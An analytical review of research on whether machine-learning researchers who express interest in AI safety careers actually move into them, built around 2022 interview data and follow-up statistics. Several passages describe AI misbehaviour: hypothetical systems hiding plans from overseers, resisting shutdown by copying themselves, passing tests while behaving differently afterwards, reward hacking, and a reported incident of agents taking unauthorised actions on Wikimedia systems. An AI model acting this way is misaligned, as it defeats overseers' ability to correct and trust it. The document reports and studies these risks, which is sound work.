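# Machine-learning researchers and AI safety careers: stated interest, reasons and actual moves

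## What counts as interest, intention and a career move

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of it is technical, and many of the people with the skills for it already work in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Several organisations want more of these researchers to move into AI safety, and have interviewed and surveyed them and offered them advice and fellowships. Organised efforts to increase the number of people working on AI safety are called field-building. These efforts have produced a fair amount of evidence on how many researchers say they might work on safety, but less on how many later do so.

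Evidence about researchers' interest in AI safety careers is easy to misread because they mean different things by "safety", and someone who says "I might" could just be polite or could have already started a job application.

### Long-term and near-term safety

Long-term safety research is meant to prevent large-scale harm from AI systems more capable than today's. Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Long-term researchers often have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do roughly all the cognitive work people do. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) defines it similarly, as AI that matches or exceeds human-level intelligence across different domains. Near-term safety research deals with problems in systems already in use, such as an image classifier that fails in fog (robustness),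 a model that leaks personal records from its training data (privacy), or a loan-scoring program that treats one group worse than another (fairness).

Near-term and long-term issues differ in more than their dates. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper on how researchers describe their priorities, also distinguishes them by how capable the AI is and by what people believe about facts and values, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*. The paper counts the slow effects of AI on international security, race relations and the distribution of power as long-term issues too. Someone who studies how face recognition will affect policing over thirty years is therefore working on a long-term issue, but not on long-term safety as defined above.

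The disagreement has also been hostile at times. According to *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, some people on the near-term side call long-term worries overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some on the long-term side hold that their problems matter far more than any nearer ones. If a researcher declines to change subject because they accept the distraction argument, it would be a mistake to attribute that choice to ignorance.

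Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities have become. Ethics here means work on fairness, accountability and transparency. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on either subject, first by keyword and then with a language model. They classed 2,874 papers as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers in the set, 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same community, though about half of these authors (2,328 of 4,564) had both safety and ethics keywords in their work. The division between safety and ethics also doesn't match the one between long-term and near-term concerns. Roytburg and Miller count robustness as a safety topic, for example, though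 plenty of robustness research concerns systems that people use now. Both communities also use the word "alignment", but safety researchers tend to mean control over what a system pursues, while ethics researchers ask whose values the system's objective represents.

More recently, the word "safety" has come to cover even more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It includes filters that keep child sexual abuse material out of training data and trials of AI's effects on users' mental health, as well as tests for systems that conceal misaligned aims from their testers.

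A fairness researcher who tells an interviewer "I already work on safety" may be telling the truth. But if the survey's designers meant long-term safety, they may count her as a supporter, or even a colleague, when she only uses the word differently. They may also record a lack of interest when a robustness specialist says she has no plans to change because she thinks she already works on safety. A survey that does not define the term cannot separate these people from those who know what long-term safety is and have decided against it.

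The boundary also shifts as the technology advances, because "more capable than today's" refers to different systems in different years. Bengio and colleagues describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing today, but some years ago a researcher could fairly have called it speculation. Researchers who answered "yes" in 2022 and in 2026 were therefore, to some extent, answering different questions.

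### From belief to job

Several steps lie between believing that advanced AI is dangerous and taking a job that tries to do something about it. The least demanding is agreeing that the risk exists. A researcher can accept the argument that a highly capable system might pursue something its designers never intended, and still carry on with her own work. The next step is believing that society should spend more on the problem. Bengio and colleagues want public and private investment in safety research to keep pace with the growth of AI capabilities, and a researcher can agree with them without intending to do safety research herself.

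Stated interest is the first step that involves the researcher's own work. For example, a computer-vision specialist might say that she might work on alignment if somebody showed her a good problem, without naming a date or a step she would take. An intention is a stated plan to take a particular step. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports on 61 people asked about their plans after a course, the vast majority of whom said that they would next seek a job, internship or fellowship. This is much firmer than "I might", but less firm than a plan to apply for a particular job by a set date.

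Actions vary just as much in size. A professor of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, adds a project if she keeps her laboratory on robotics but gives one doctoral student a project on reward hacking, where a program finds a way to score well without doing the task. If she wound down the robotics and turned the whole group to alignment, she would be changing research direction. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of 97 interviews with researchers from 2022, describes the actions that interviewees later reported as running up to "a complete research upheaval". The largest action is a change of employer, as when an engineer leaves the advertising team of a large company for a government institute that tests AI models.

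People do not have to take these steps in order. A doctoral student may join an alignment project because his supervisor has a grant for it, and come to believe in the risk later or never. Others have already made the move. The analysis of the 2022 interviews found three people who already worked on alignment, and a "yes" from them does not mean they are about to move. Any figure for "interest" should exclude such people, or at least be reported with their number.

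### What people intend and what they do

Psychologists have studied how far people act on their intentions for about fifty years, mostly in connection with health. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) define a behavioural intention as a self-instruction or decision to act, such as "I intend to exercise five times a week". They distinguish it from a goal intention, such as "I intend to get fit". Much of what researchers say about safety ("I'd like to help with this at some point") is weaker than even a goal intention. Stated interest should therefore predict action less well than intentions do in the studies below.

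The best-known estimate of the correlation between intentions and later behaviour comes from a 2002 review by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran, who pooled ten earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015) report in *Implementation intentions* that the review covered 422 studies and 82,107 participants, and that intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in later behaviour. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Later estimates are lower. Conner and Norman combine six meta-analyses covering 465 studies in total and find a correlation of 0.42, or about 18% of the variance. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) find a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies and 47,548 people in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*.

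Even 0.42 probably overstates how closely intention is linked to an actual change of career. Many people who intend to exercise next month exercised last month, so part of the correlation reflects habit rather than intention. In the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account, Conner and Norman put the remaining correlation at 0.22, which they still class as a medium to large effect by conventional standards. A researcher who has never worked on alignment has no such habit, so 0.22 looks like the better guide.

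Correlations also don't show that intentions cause behaviour, since keen people may differ from others in ways that produce both. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) addresses this by combining 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, and then measured both groups' behaviour. On average, the treatments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Assuming normal distributions, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%.

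Conner and Norman note that the same meta-analysis included 15 more studies in which treatments barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Treatments evidently also affect behaviour in other ways, for instance by making people more confident that they can act. Later reviews of studies with the same design found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. One from 2012, with 11 experiments on physical activity, found 0.45 for intention and 0.15 for behaviour, while one from 2016, with 25 experiments on activity and diet, found 0.64 and 0.41. A programme that persuades researchers to want to work on safety should therefore change what they do somewhat, but less than it changes what they say.

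Averages do not show who fails to follow through. In *‘Inclined abstainers’*, Orbell and Sheeran (1998) asked 166 women who had never had a cervical screening test about their motivation to have one, then checked their medical records a year later. Of those who had said they were willing, 57% had not been screened. People fall into four groups, depending on whether they intended to act and whether they did. The percentages in the table are medians across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening from Sheeran's 2002 review, as reported by Prestwich and colleagues. Those for inclined actors and disinclined abstainers are calculated by subtraction.

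| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | Inclined actor: 53% of intenders | Inclined abstainer: 47% of intenders |
| Did not intend to act | Disinclined actor: 7% of non-intenders | Disinclined abstainer: 93% of non-intenders |

Orbell and Sheeran found that inclined abstainers, who say they will act and do not, account for most of the gap between intention and behaviour, while disinclined actors, who say they will not act and then do, account for little of it. A less famous result, which may matter more here, is that the women's beliefs about the test and the disease predicted who was willing to go but did not reliably predict which of the willing women went. If researchers are similar, the reasons they give for their interest in safety will be a poor guide to which of them move.

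The finding about which group matters most depends on how many people intend to act. Suppose 50 researchers in 100 intend to take some step. Using the medians above, 23 or 24 of them become inclined abstainers, and three or four of the rest become disinclined actors. If only 10 in 100 intend to take the step, about five of them do, but so do about six of the 90 who said no, so slightly more of the people who act had said no. This is only an illustration, because the 7% figure is about condoms and clinics and may well be too high for research careers. But it is a reason to follow up everyone who answered a survey, not just those who said yes.

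### How career moves differ from health behaviour

The 47% figure can't be applied directly to job changes. A woman who wants a screening test can generally book one, but a researcher who wants a job in alignment needs an employer to offer it. Prestwich and colleagues point out that people can only carry out an intention if they have actual control over the behaviour. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) include the need for other people's cooperation, skills, resources and time among the things that make a goal difficult, and people act on their intentions less often when the goal is difficult. Someone who applies to six safety teams and is rejected by all of them would also appear in the table as an inclined abstainer, though she did everything in her power to move. For moves that depend on an offer, it is therefore fairer to count applications.

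Career moves are also rare and slow. Sheeran and Webb observe that people tend to miss opportunities that are brief or infrequent or have deadlines, and that many goals fail at the preparatory stage. A fellowship may take applications once a year and expect applicants to have done some relevant work already. Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady and at 0.27 among people whose intentions wavered. A researcher has months to waver, and may have good reasons to, for example after working out what skills, collaborators and funding they would give up.

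In some ways, though, a career move may be easier to carry through than exercise. Exercise has to be kept up every week despite tiredness and old habits, whereas a signed contract largely keeps a person in the new job. Conner and Norman also report that experiments that changed attitudes had larger effects on infrequent acts, such as cancer screening, than on daily ones, such as diet. Planning helps too. Sheeran and Webb report that, across 94 studies, people who decided in advance when and how they would act did better than people who only intended to act, by 0.65 standard deviations. An adviser can help a researcher choose an opening and a date to apply, but planning won't produce an offer.

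It seems likely that fewer than half of the researchers who intend to change employer will have done so a year later. The health figures may be roughly right for researchers who intend to add a project, because a professor with some freedom over her students' topics can do that within a month without asking anyone.

All of this assumes that the questions about intention and action concern the same thing. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, restate the old rule that the two must match in target, action, context and time, and warn that a mismatch makes intentions look less predictive than they are. Their example is a study that asks people whether they mean to exercise regularly over six months and then asks how many minutes they exercised last week. The equivalent for researchers would be to ask "Would you be interested in working on AI alignment?" and, half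 a year later, "Have you done anything differently at work?" Someone could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second, because they may still be interested and may never have meant to start that year.

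## Interviews with 97 researchers in 2022: who would work on alignment, and why

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers by video for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates explained two arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked many of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. The sample is small, but people who hesitate or refuse can explain why in an interview.

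### The sample and the questions

According to the project's summary page, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The other five were recommended, and *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes them as generally more senior people at particular organisations who had thought about alignment much more than the other interviewees.

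Of the 97 researchers, 66 worked only in universities, 21 only in companies, seven in both and three in research institutes. PhD students were the largest group, with 38. The median age, which Gates estimated from graduation dates, was 30. Eighty-seven were men, and 57 worked in the United States.

Gates recruited the researchers by cold email and paid them for their time. The email introduced a study of how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of the field. It did not mention AI safety, though one of its sample questions asked about the largest benefits and risks of AI. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, which would mean more than 1,800 emails for 92 interviews. Gates thinks the people who replied were sociable, had time, and wanted to help or wanted the money. With so few replies, choosing names at random does little to guarantee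 a representative sample. But the email gave people who already worried about AI no special reason to reply, whereas an invitation to discuss AI risk would have.

The interview began with the researcher's hopes and worries about AI. Gates then asked when, if ever, AGI would exist, describing it loosely as systems that could replace people in all current jobs. Next, Gates presented the two arguments. The first was that very capable systems will end up pursuing something slightly different from what their designers intended, which makes them dangerous. Gates illustrated it with an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody yet knows how to turn wishes like these into a mathematical objective, and perhaps nobody will when such systems exist.

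The second argument is that these systems will have an incentive to make sure "they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals". The AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If people approve its plans based on a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them refuse. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, so nobody has to give it a survival instinct. Philosophers call this an instrumental incentive, a reason to want something because it helps with other goals.

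Finally, Gates tried to find out whether the researchers would work on AI alignment, but the wording of the question varied a lot. Gates asked some what would motivate them to do this work, and asked others to imagine that they were already doing it a year later and explain how that had happened. The second version assumes that they made the move, so it probably draws out more conditional interest than a direct question would.

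Gates was also not neutral, and argued back when interviewees raised objections. At Stanford in June 2022, Gates (2022) said there was "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI". Gates founded Arkose, a nonprofit that supports machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, according to *Vael Gates*, a profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The interviews more likely overstate interest than understate it, because a researcher who has just spent most of an hour with a friendly interviewer who cares about alignment has some reason to sound interested.

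### How many were interested

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) counts three people who already worked on alignment, 13 who were interested with conditions, 35 who said no and 46 without a usable answer. Fifty-five people gave some response to the question, so four of them must have given answers that fit none of the first three categories. The label for the 13, "Interested in long-term safety but", records a stated interest but no intention.

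Some of the 35 had answered yes because they worked on near-term safety, but the analysis counted them as a no because Gates was asking about long-term safety. Only 30 interviewees ever received the label "no", so at least five of the 35 had never refused.

Gates tended not to put the question to people who thought AGI would never come or who rejected the two arguments, because it would only have frustrated them. Gates also asked it more often in later interviews. So some of the 42 people with no response were sceptics, and others were interviewed early.

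The share who were interested therefore depends on what those 42 would have said:

| Assumption about the people with no response | Interested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They would have answered like the others | 13 of 55 | 24% |
| All of them would have declined | 13 of 97 | 13% |
| All of them would have been interested | 55 of 97 | 57% |

The last row is arithmetically possible but not believable, and the first row is too high, because of why Gates skipped many of these people. The published percentages allow a more careful estimate. Of the 73 people who said at some point that AGI would come, 45 gave a clear answer about alignment work, and 13 of those were interested. If the other 28 had answered in the same proportions, about eight more would have been interested. If everyone else had declined, the total would be 21 of 97, or 22%. This is probably still too high, because Gates also skipped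 people who expected AGI but rejected the arguments. A range of 13% to 22% seems fair for this group, before allowing for chance. With so few people, chance alone puts a 95% interval of about 8% to 22% around the 13% figure.

The labeling also adds some error. One person read the transcripts and assigned most of the labels, with help and occasional corrections from Gates. Neither worked blind, and Gates did not check the labels comprehensively. "I might, if someone showed me a good problem" is close to "no, unless someone shows me a good problem", so a reader could easily put the same answer in either category. Moving three people from one label to the other would change 24% to 18% or 29%, depending on the direction.

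Gates doubts the measure too, and "wasn't super convinced" that any of the 13 would act. Five or six months later, none of them reported having acted.

### Reasons for and against

In the June talk, Gates gave the answers in short phrases that may not be the researchers' exact words. Almost all of the interested researchers wanted to learn more about the problem, needed a more specific research question, or wanted some incentive to take it up. Some called the field "somewhat pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet agreed on the questions or how to answer them.

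A PhD student has a serious reason to hesitate about working on alignment if she can't look up which problems are open and what would count as progress on them, as she could in an established subfield. She has a few years to produce results that examiners and reviewers will recognise. Without that guidance, she risks her degree on her own guess about what matters, however convincing she finds the case for worrying about AI.

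Gates came to think that many interviewees had understood the question more narrowly than intended, as "Do I have enough research flexibility to work on an alignment-related project" on a topic close to what they already did. Their idea of alignment also varied, and some took it to mean ethics. If Gates is right, most of the 13 were considering adding a project, and very few were considering a change of direction or employer. Gates concluded that people who want to recruit researchers should offer them concrete technical problems close to their current work, because general philosophical ideas don't give them a specific task to start on.

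The people who declined often said that alignment was not their problem. They had other priorities, interests and skills, or held a position that left no room for it. One answered, "I'm not in AI". Specialisation works this way in every science, and someone who has spent eight years learning to model neurons may well contribute more by continuing than by starting again as a beginner in alignment. Gates remarked that most people had little interest in switching fields, "which makes sense".

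Others wanted "examples in current systems". How fair this was depends on which of the two arguments they had in mind. For the first, Gates could point to a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded a program for points, expecting it to finish the course. Instead, it went round in circles collecting bonus items that kept reappearing. A sceptic could reply that a programmer would notice this within minutes and change the reward, so it is an example of the failure but not of the danger. For the second argument, there was no example. Gates told the Stanford audience that "nothing like this happens in current day AI systems", and attributed this to the systems' limited ability to reason. A researcher who declined to reorganise her work around a behaviour no system had shown was applying the same standard of evidence as she would to any other claim in her field.

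Another group felt unqualified, or "not at the forefront". Some may have been modest, but if the dangerous systems will come from a handful of well-funded companies, a researcher at a small university with a few graphics cards has reason to doubt that she could study them. This objection is weaker if she can do useful work on small models, which relates to the request for a specific question.

Some said they would work on the safety of present systems instead. Gates recalled that one person had already tried long-term safety work and found it depressing because they had not found other people doing it.

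Most of these reasons are about fit, evidence, or what the researcher would have to give up, and few are about whether the risk arguments are true. That doesn't show that such doubts are rare, because Gates mostly skipped people who rejected the arguments, and they would presumably have given that as their reason. Still, among those who answered, being persuaded by the arguments was quite separate from being interested in working on alignment.

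### What goes with interest

The table counts only people who gave a clear answer about alignment work. The head counts are calculated from the percentages in the published analysis. The last column combines people who were interested in alignment work with the three who already did it, because the analysis does the same for several of these comparisons.

| Group | Clear answer | Interested or already working |
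|---|---|---|
| Said at some point that AGI will come | 45 | 16 (36%) |
| Said only that AGI will not come | 5 | 0 |
| Had heard of AI safety | 41 | 15 (37%) |
| Had not heard of AI safety | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| Had not heard of AI alignment | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| Accepted the alignment argument | 37 | 12 (32%) |
| Did not accept it | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| Accepted the argument about incentives | 41 | 14 (34%) |
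| Did not accept it | 8 | 2 (25%) |

Belief in AGI looks like the strongest predictor of interest in alignment work, but the evidence is thin. Of the 73 researchers who thought AGI would come, 16 (22%) were interested in working on alignment or already did, compared with none of the 21 who said only that it would not. These totals include people with no answer about alignment, and Gates had a clear answer from just five of the 21. If belief in AGI made no difference, there would still be about a one in eight chance that all five would say no.

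The dates people gave offer somewhat better support. Researchers who expected AGI later were less interested, and those who put it more than 200 years off were about as uninterested as those who ruled it out. All three researchers already working on alignment expected AGI within 50 years. The groups are tiny, but the pattern is unsurprising, since few people would change their work to prevent something they don't think will happen. Gates calls the belief that AGI will come approximately a prerequisite for concern about the risk.

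The next pair of figures, on whether people had heard of AI safety, is similar. The 10% is one person out of ten, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in ten. The 37% falls to 32% without the three researchers already in the field, who had presumably heard of AI safety. Excluding the same three also removes the difference between people who had and hadn't heard of alignment in particular, with six of 22 interested in one group and seven of 26 in the other, or 27% in both.

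Interest in alignment work did not visibly depend on whether researchers accepted the alignment argument. Among those who answered both questions, 24% of those who accepted it were interested (9 of 37), compared with 31% of those who did not (4 of 13). The three researchers already in the field had all accepted it, and counting them as interested makes the two rates nearly equal. The four who were interested without accepting this central argument for the work may have found the technical questions attractive anyway, or thought that a problem could deserve study without being dangerous.

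The interviews may understate the link between accepting the argument and wanting to work on alignment. Gates usually didn't ask people who rejected the argument whether they would do the work, and the few Gates did ask may have seemed unusually open. Gates thinks that asking everyone would have found more people who rejected both, making the link somewhat closer. Even so, 25 of the 37 people who accepted the argument and gave a clear answer said no, so persuading people that the risk is real was evidently not enough to interest most of them in working on it.

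People who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index than the rest, but interest in alignment work did not vary with h-index. The h-index is a rough measure of a researcher's standing. Someone with an h-index of 8, the median here, has published eight papers with at least eight citations each. Among 67 academics, those at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 and a p-value of 0.002. This means that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 0.2% of the time if there were really no relation.

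That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis compared many traits with many answers and did not correct for this. One set of comparisons contained at least 366 pairs, of which 17 had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 18. This is only a rough check because the comparisons overlap, but it suggests that most of the apparent findings about who is sympathetic or interested could be noise, and the result about university rank may be too.

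Gates calls the results by research field chaotic and says that they "should not be trusted". When the analysis sorted people by their public profiles, specialists in natural language processing, who build systems that handle text, were the most interested, but only six of them had answered. When it sorted people by their own descriptions in the interview, researchers in computer systems stood out, but that result rests on four answers. Age made no visible difference to interest, and academics were slightly more interested than people in industry.

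### Objections to the risk arguments

Gates seldom asked the sceptics whether they would work on alignment, so their objections to the two arguments are the best available indication of the reasons they would have given. Fifty-five people accepted the alignment argument at some point, 40 never did and two gave no answer. Fifty-five also accepted the argument about incentives at some point, while 36 never did and six gave no answer. At least 18 people called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another. Gates answered many of the objections during the interviews or in the June talk. *AI safety arguments*, an interactive guide based mostly on these conversations, also sets out common arguments and counterarguments.

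Some researchers rejected the premise that AGI will ever exist, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. Others thought AGI would need a body, human creativity, or a full understanding of the brain. Gates replied that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. This is a good answer to the claim that AGI is impossible, but not to the claim that it is far away.

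A related objection was that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates largely agreed. People who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, and could hardly have made much progress on its problems. Gates accepted that people should probably wait before worrying much if AGI is 300 years away, but thought there was a case that it might come in 10, 20 or 40 years. The disagreement is therefore only about when AGI will arrive.

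Other interviewees expected ordinary development to solve the problem, because companies want products that do what customers ask, test them before release, and fix what goes wrong. Gates was unsure, given who builds these systems and what their goals are. Better-informed optimists have made the same argument. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* covers conversations between researchers at AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, and prominent people who were relatively optimistic about safety. One reason they gave was that AI researchers would stop and correct a broken system rather than patch it and release it again. A reader answered that ordinary programmers don't behave this way, and asked what would make AI developers more careful.

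Neither side can settle this from software companies' past behavior, because much depends on whether the failures are visible. Companies fix bugs that crash a program, but a system that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards would pass the tests. This is why Gates turned to the argument about incentives when people appealed to testing. That reply only works for someone who already accepts the argument, since a researcher who thinks systems will have no reason to hide anything can consistently rely on tests.

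Several people objected that humans have alignment problems too, since they quarrel, deceive each other and want different things, yet civilisation carries on. Gates replied that most people have much less power than a very general AI would have, that people share a biology and so resemble each other more than they would resemble an AI, and that designers can choose what kind of AI to build. The difference in power matters most. Conflicting aims are tolerable among humans partly because no single person can overpower everybody else, and the objection depends on this still being true with a very general AI.

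Perhaps the neatest objection was that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. No tool does exactly what its maker intended, and people use imperfect tools safely every day. Gates's talk invited this reply, because it presented the case for extinction risk in terms of systems "not perfectly aligned with human values". The objection succeeds only if people can notice small errors and correct them over time. According to the second argument, a capable system would resist correction, so the first version would have to be nearly right. Someone who doubts the second argument therefore has a good reason not to worry much about the first.

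Interviewees were more sceptical of this second argument than Gates's Stanford audience was. Many said that nobody would design a reward (the score a system learns to maximise) that made the system avoid being switched off. Some suggested not telling the system that it could be switched off, but Gates thought that a system capable of running a company would work this out. Others said that people could always pull the plug, and Gates answered that such a system might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere on the internet. Interviewees also suggested human oversight, possibly with one AI monitoring another. Gates favoured good oversight but doubted that putting a person in charge would be enough if the system could reason better than that person and deceive them. Gates's replies all depend on the system understanding its own situation and planning around it. In 2022 this was a prediction, and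 interviewees could reasonably consider it unlikely.

One researcher gave a more technical reason to doubt it. GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time, had learned from text by huge numbers of people, so in a sense it contained many personalities. The researcher asked how far this would "interfere with its ability to create and execute plans", even if one of the personalities wanted something terrible. A reader of the transcripts Gates had posted replied that developers would make systems more coherent as they made them more useful. Another reader argued that the opening words of a prompt were already enough to hold the model to one identity. The first reader accepted the point about GPT-3 but expected it not to hold for later systems, which people could check a few years later.

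The remaining objections were about priorities. Seventeen people said that misuse of AI by humans was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and several interviewees brought up nuclear war. A person can accept both of Gates's arguments and still hold either of these views. Seven people said that they would need to know what type of AGI was coming before they could make it safe, an objection similar to the complaint about the lack of a specific question.

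### What may have changed since 2022

Gates noted in June 2022 that the interviews were already slightly out of date because they came before that spring's new models. One of these, Gato, used a single network to play video games, describe images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public later that year. Some of the reasons people gave in the interviews probably hold up better now than others.

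The request for examples in current systems is now the most dated of the objections. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 statement in which Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, confirmed unauthorised activity by "rogue" agents from OpenAI. The agents edited Wikimedia's wikis, sent heavy traffic to its servers and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. Willison's best guess is that most of this came from a swarm of agents being trained for research tasks. An interviewee who asked in 2022 for a case of capable systems doing something their designers had not authorised would now have one from outside a toy game, and it affected another organisation. The incident does not show that the agents tried to avoid being shut down, so it supports the first of Gates's arguments more than the second. It also bears on the objection about GPT-3, since agents that look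 for ways to fetch blocked material are carrying out at least short plans.

Fewer researchers today would probably say that they can't see current progress leading to AGI. There is only weak evidence that expecting AGI soon makes people more interested in alignment, but if it does, a repeat of the study should find more interest, and fewer people would go unasked. Researchers may also have become more convinced of the risk without becoming much more willing to work on it, like the 25 people in 2022 who accepted the alignment argument but still said no.

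Better models do little to weaken the other reasons. A neuroscientist still has eight years of training in her own subject, and a university group with little computing power may feel further from the forefront than it did in 2022. Whether researchers can now find a specific alignment question near their own work depends on how much the field has published since then and how well people outside it know those publications.

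## The follow-up: which interviewees reported acting

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers three yes-or-no questions. One was whether Gates could publish an anonymised transcript. The other two were "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?"

Eighty-two people replied (95%), which surprised Gates, who had received replies to fewer than 5% of the original cold emails. Non-response can't have distorted the results much, because the share reporting a new action would have been between 14% and 19% whatever the four people who didn't reply had answered. Gates left out the other 11 interviewees because they had agreed in advance to share their transcripts. Those 11 included all five recommended researchers, so the follow-up covers only people Gates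 had found through their conference submissions.

Forty-two of the 82 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) reported a new action at work. At least 30 people therefore reported a lasting effect on their beliefs but no new action at work.

The question about beliefs also did not specify a direction of change, so a researcher who came away more certain that the worry was overblown could truthfully answer yes. Among the 47 who accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. The overall figure of 51% therefore shows that many people remembered the conversation and thought it mattered, but not that it persuaded them.

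### Interest and action

None of the 12 people who reported a new action had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. The table compares the two sets of answers. Some of the head counts come from published percentages and the rest from subtraction.

| Answer about alignment work in the interview | New action | No new action | Replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested, with conditions | 0 | 11 | 11 |
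| Already working on it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| No | 7 (25%) | 21 | 28 |
| No usable answer | 5 (12%) | 36 | 41 |
| Everyone | 12 (15%) | 70 | 82 |

In the two-by-two table of intention and action, the 11 interested people would count as inclined abstainers, the seven who said no and then acted as disinclined actors, and the other 21 who said no as disinclined abstainers. No one would count as an inclined actor. In the health studies, by contrast, about half of the people who intended to act did so, compared with only 7% of the others.

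These labels fit the interviewees badly, though. The 11 had said only that they might work on alignment if certain conditions were met, so they had not broken any promise. The seven had turned down alignment research, but they could still do something else new at work. A computer-vision researcher, for example, might have told Gates that alignment was not for her, then started checking her group's models for unfair errors because the interview had made her think about harm. She would appear in the table as a disinclined actor, although her words and actions were consistent.

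Gates found the result strange and took it as a reason to trust the measure of interest less. That seems right, but it is worth working out how strange the result is.

### How much of this could be chance

None of the 11 interested people reported acting, compared with seven of the 28 who said no. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two groups this small. If interest has nothing to do with action, the result is like shuffling 39 cards, seven of them marked "acted", and dealing 11 to the interested group.

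The interested group gets none of the seven marked cards in about 8% of deals. A two-sided test also counts deals at least as unlikely in the other direction, where the group gets four or more, and these make up roughly another 8%. The p-value is therefore about 0.16, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided roughly one time in six. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if that probability is below one in twenty.

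The published analysis makes the result look somewhat stronger because it treats the 25% rate as exact. At that rate, about three of the 11 interested people would have acted, and the chance of seeing none would be about 4%. But the rate comes from only seven of 28 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 45%. Fisher's test accounts for that uncertainty.

The analysis also gives a correlation of -0.31 between interest and new actions, with a p-value of 0.049. The correlation counts as interested two people who already worked on alignment and were unlikely to change their work after an introductory conversation about it. The p-value also relies on an approximation that is poor for numbers this small. An exact test on the same 41 people gives a p-value of 0.08.

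The result is also fragile, because the distinction between "no" and "interested" was unclear. If one of the seven had received the other label, the comparison would be one of 12 against six of 27, with a p-value of about 0.40. Comparing the 11 with everyone else who replied and did not already work on alignment (12 of 69 acted) gives a p-value of about 0.20.

Even if none of the 11 had reported an action, that would not have shown convincingly that interested people act less. To show that they act more, seven of the 11 would have had to report one. The comparison could have detected only a very large difference, so it is weak evidence about a moderate one.

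The 95% interval for none out of 11 runs from 0% to about 28%. If interested researchers acted as often as people with firm intentions did in the health studies (53%), the chance that all 11 would report nothing would be about one in 4,000. So an interviewee's "I might" predicted action much less reliably than a firm intention did, at least for actions the interviewee would later attribute to the interview.

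In this group, stated interest did not predict action, which is a reason not to count interested people as future colleagues. The data do not show that interest makes people less likely to act, or that recruiters should prefer researchers who say they are not interested.

### Other explanations

Chance is enough to explain the pattern, but the way Gates asked the questions could also have contributed.

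The email asked what the interview had caused, not whether the person had taken up safety work. Someone who already planned an alignment project in February and began it in May should therefore have answered no. If the interested people had more such plans, the question would have missed some of their actions. But almost all of them had named something they still needed first, which people with a project ready to start don't usually do.

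A related possibility is that the interested people already knew the arguments, so the interview gave them little reason to change anything. There is some support for this. Almost everyone who reported a new action had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. The published correlation implies that one of the 31 people who had heard of it acted, compared with 10 of the 50 who had not. (The twelfth person who acted has no label for this.)

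But seven of the 13 interested people had not heard of alignment either, and none of the seven reported acting. If they had acted at the same 20% rate as other newcomers, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of them had anything to report. Prior knowledge probably explains part of why no interested person reported acting, but it can't explain the result for these seven.

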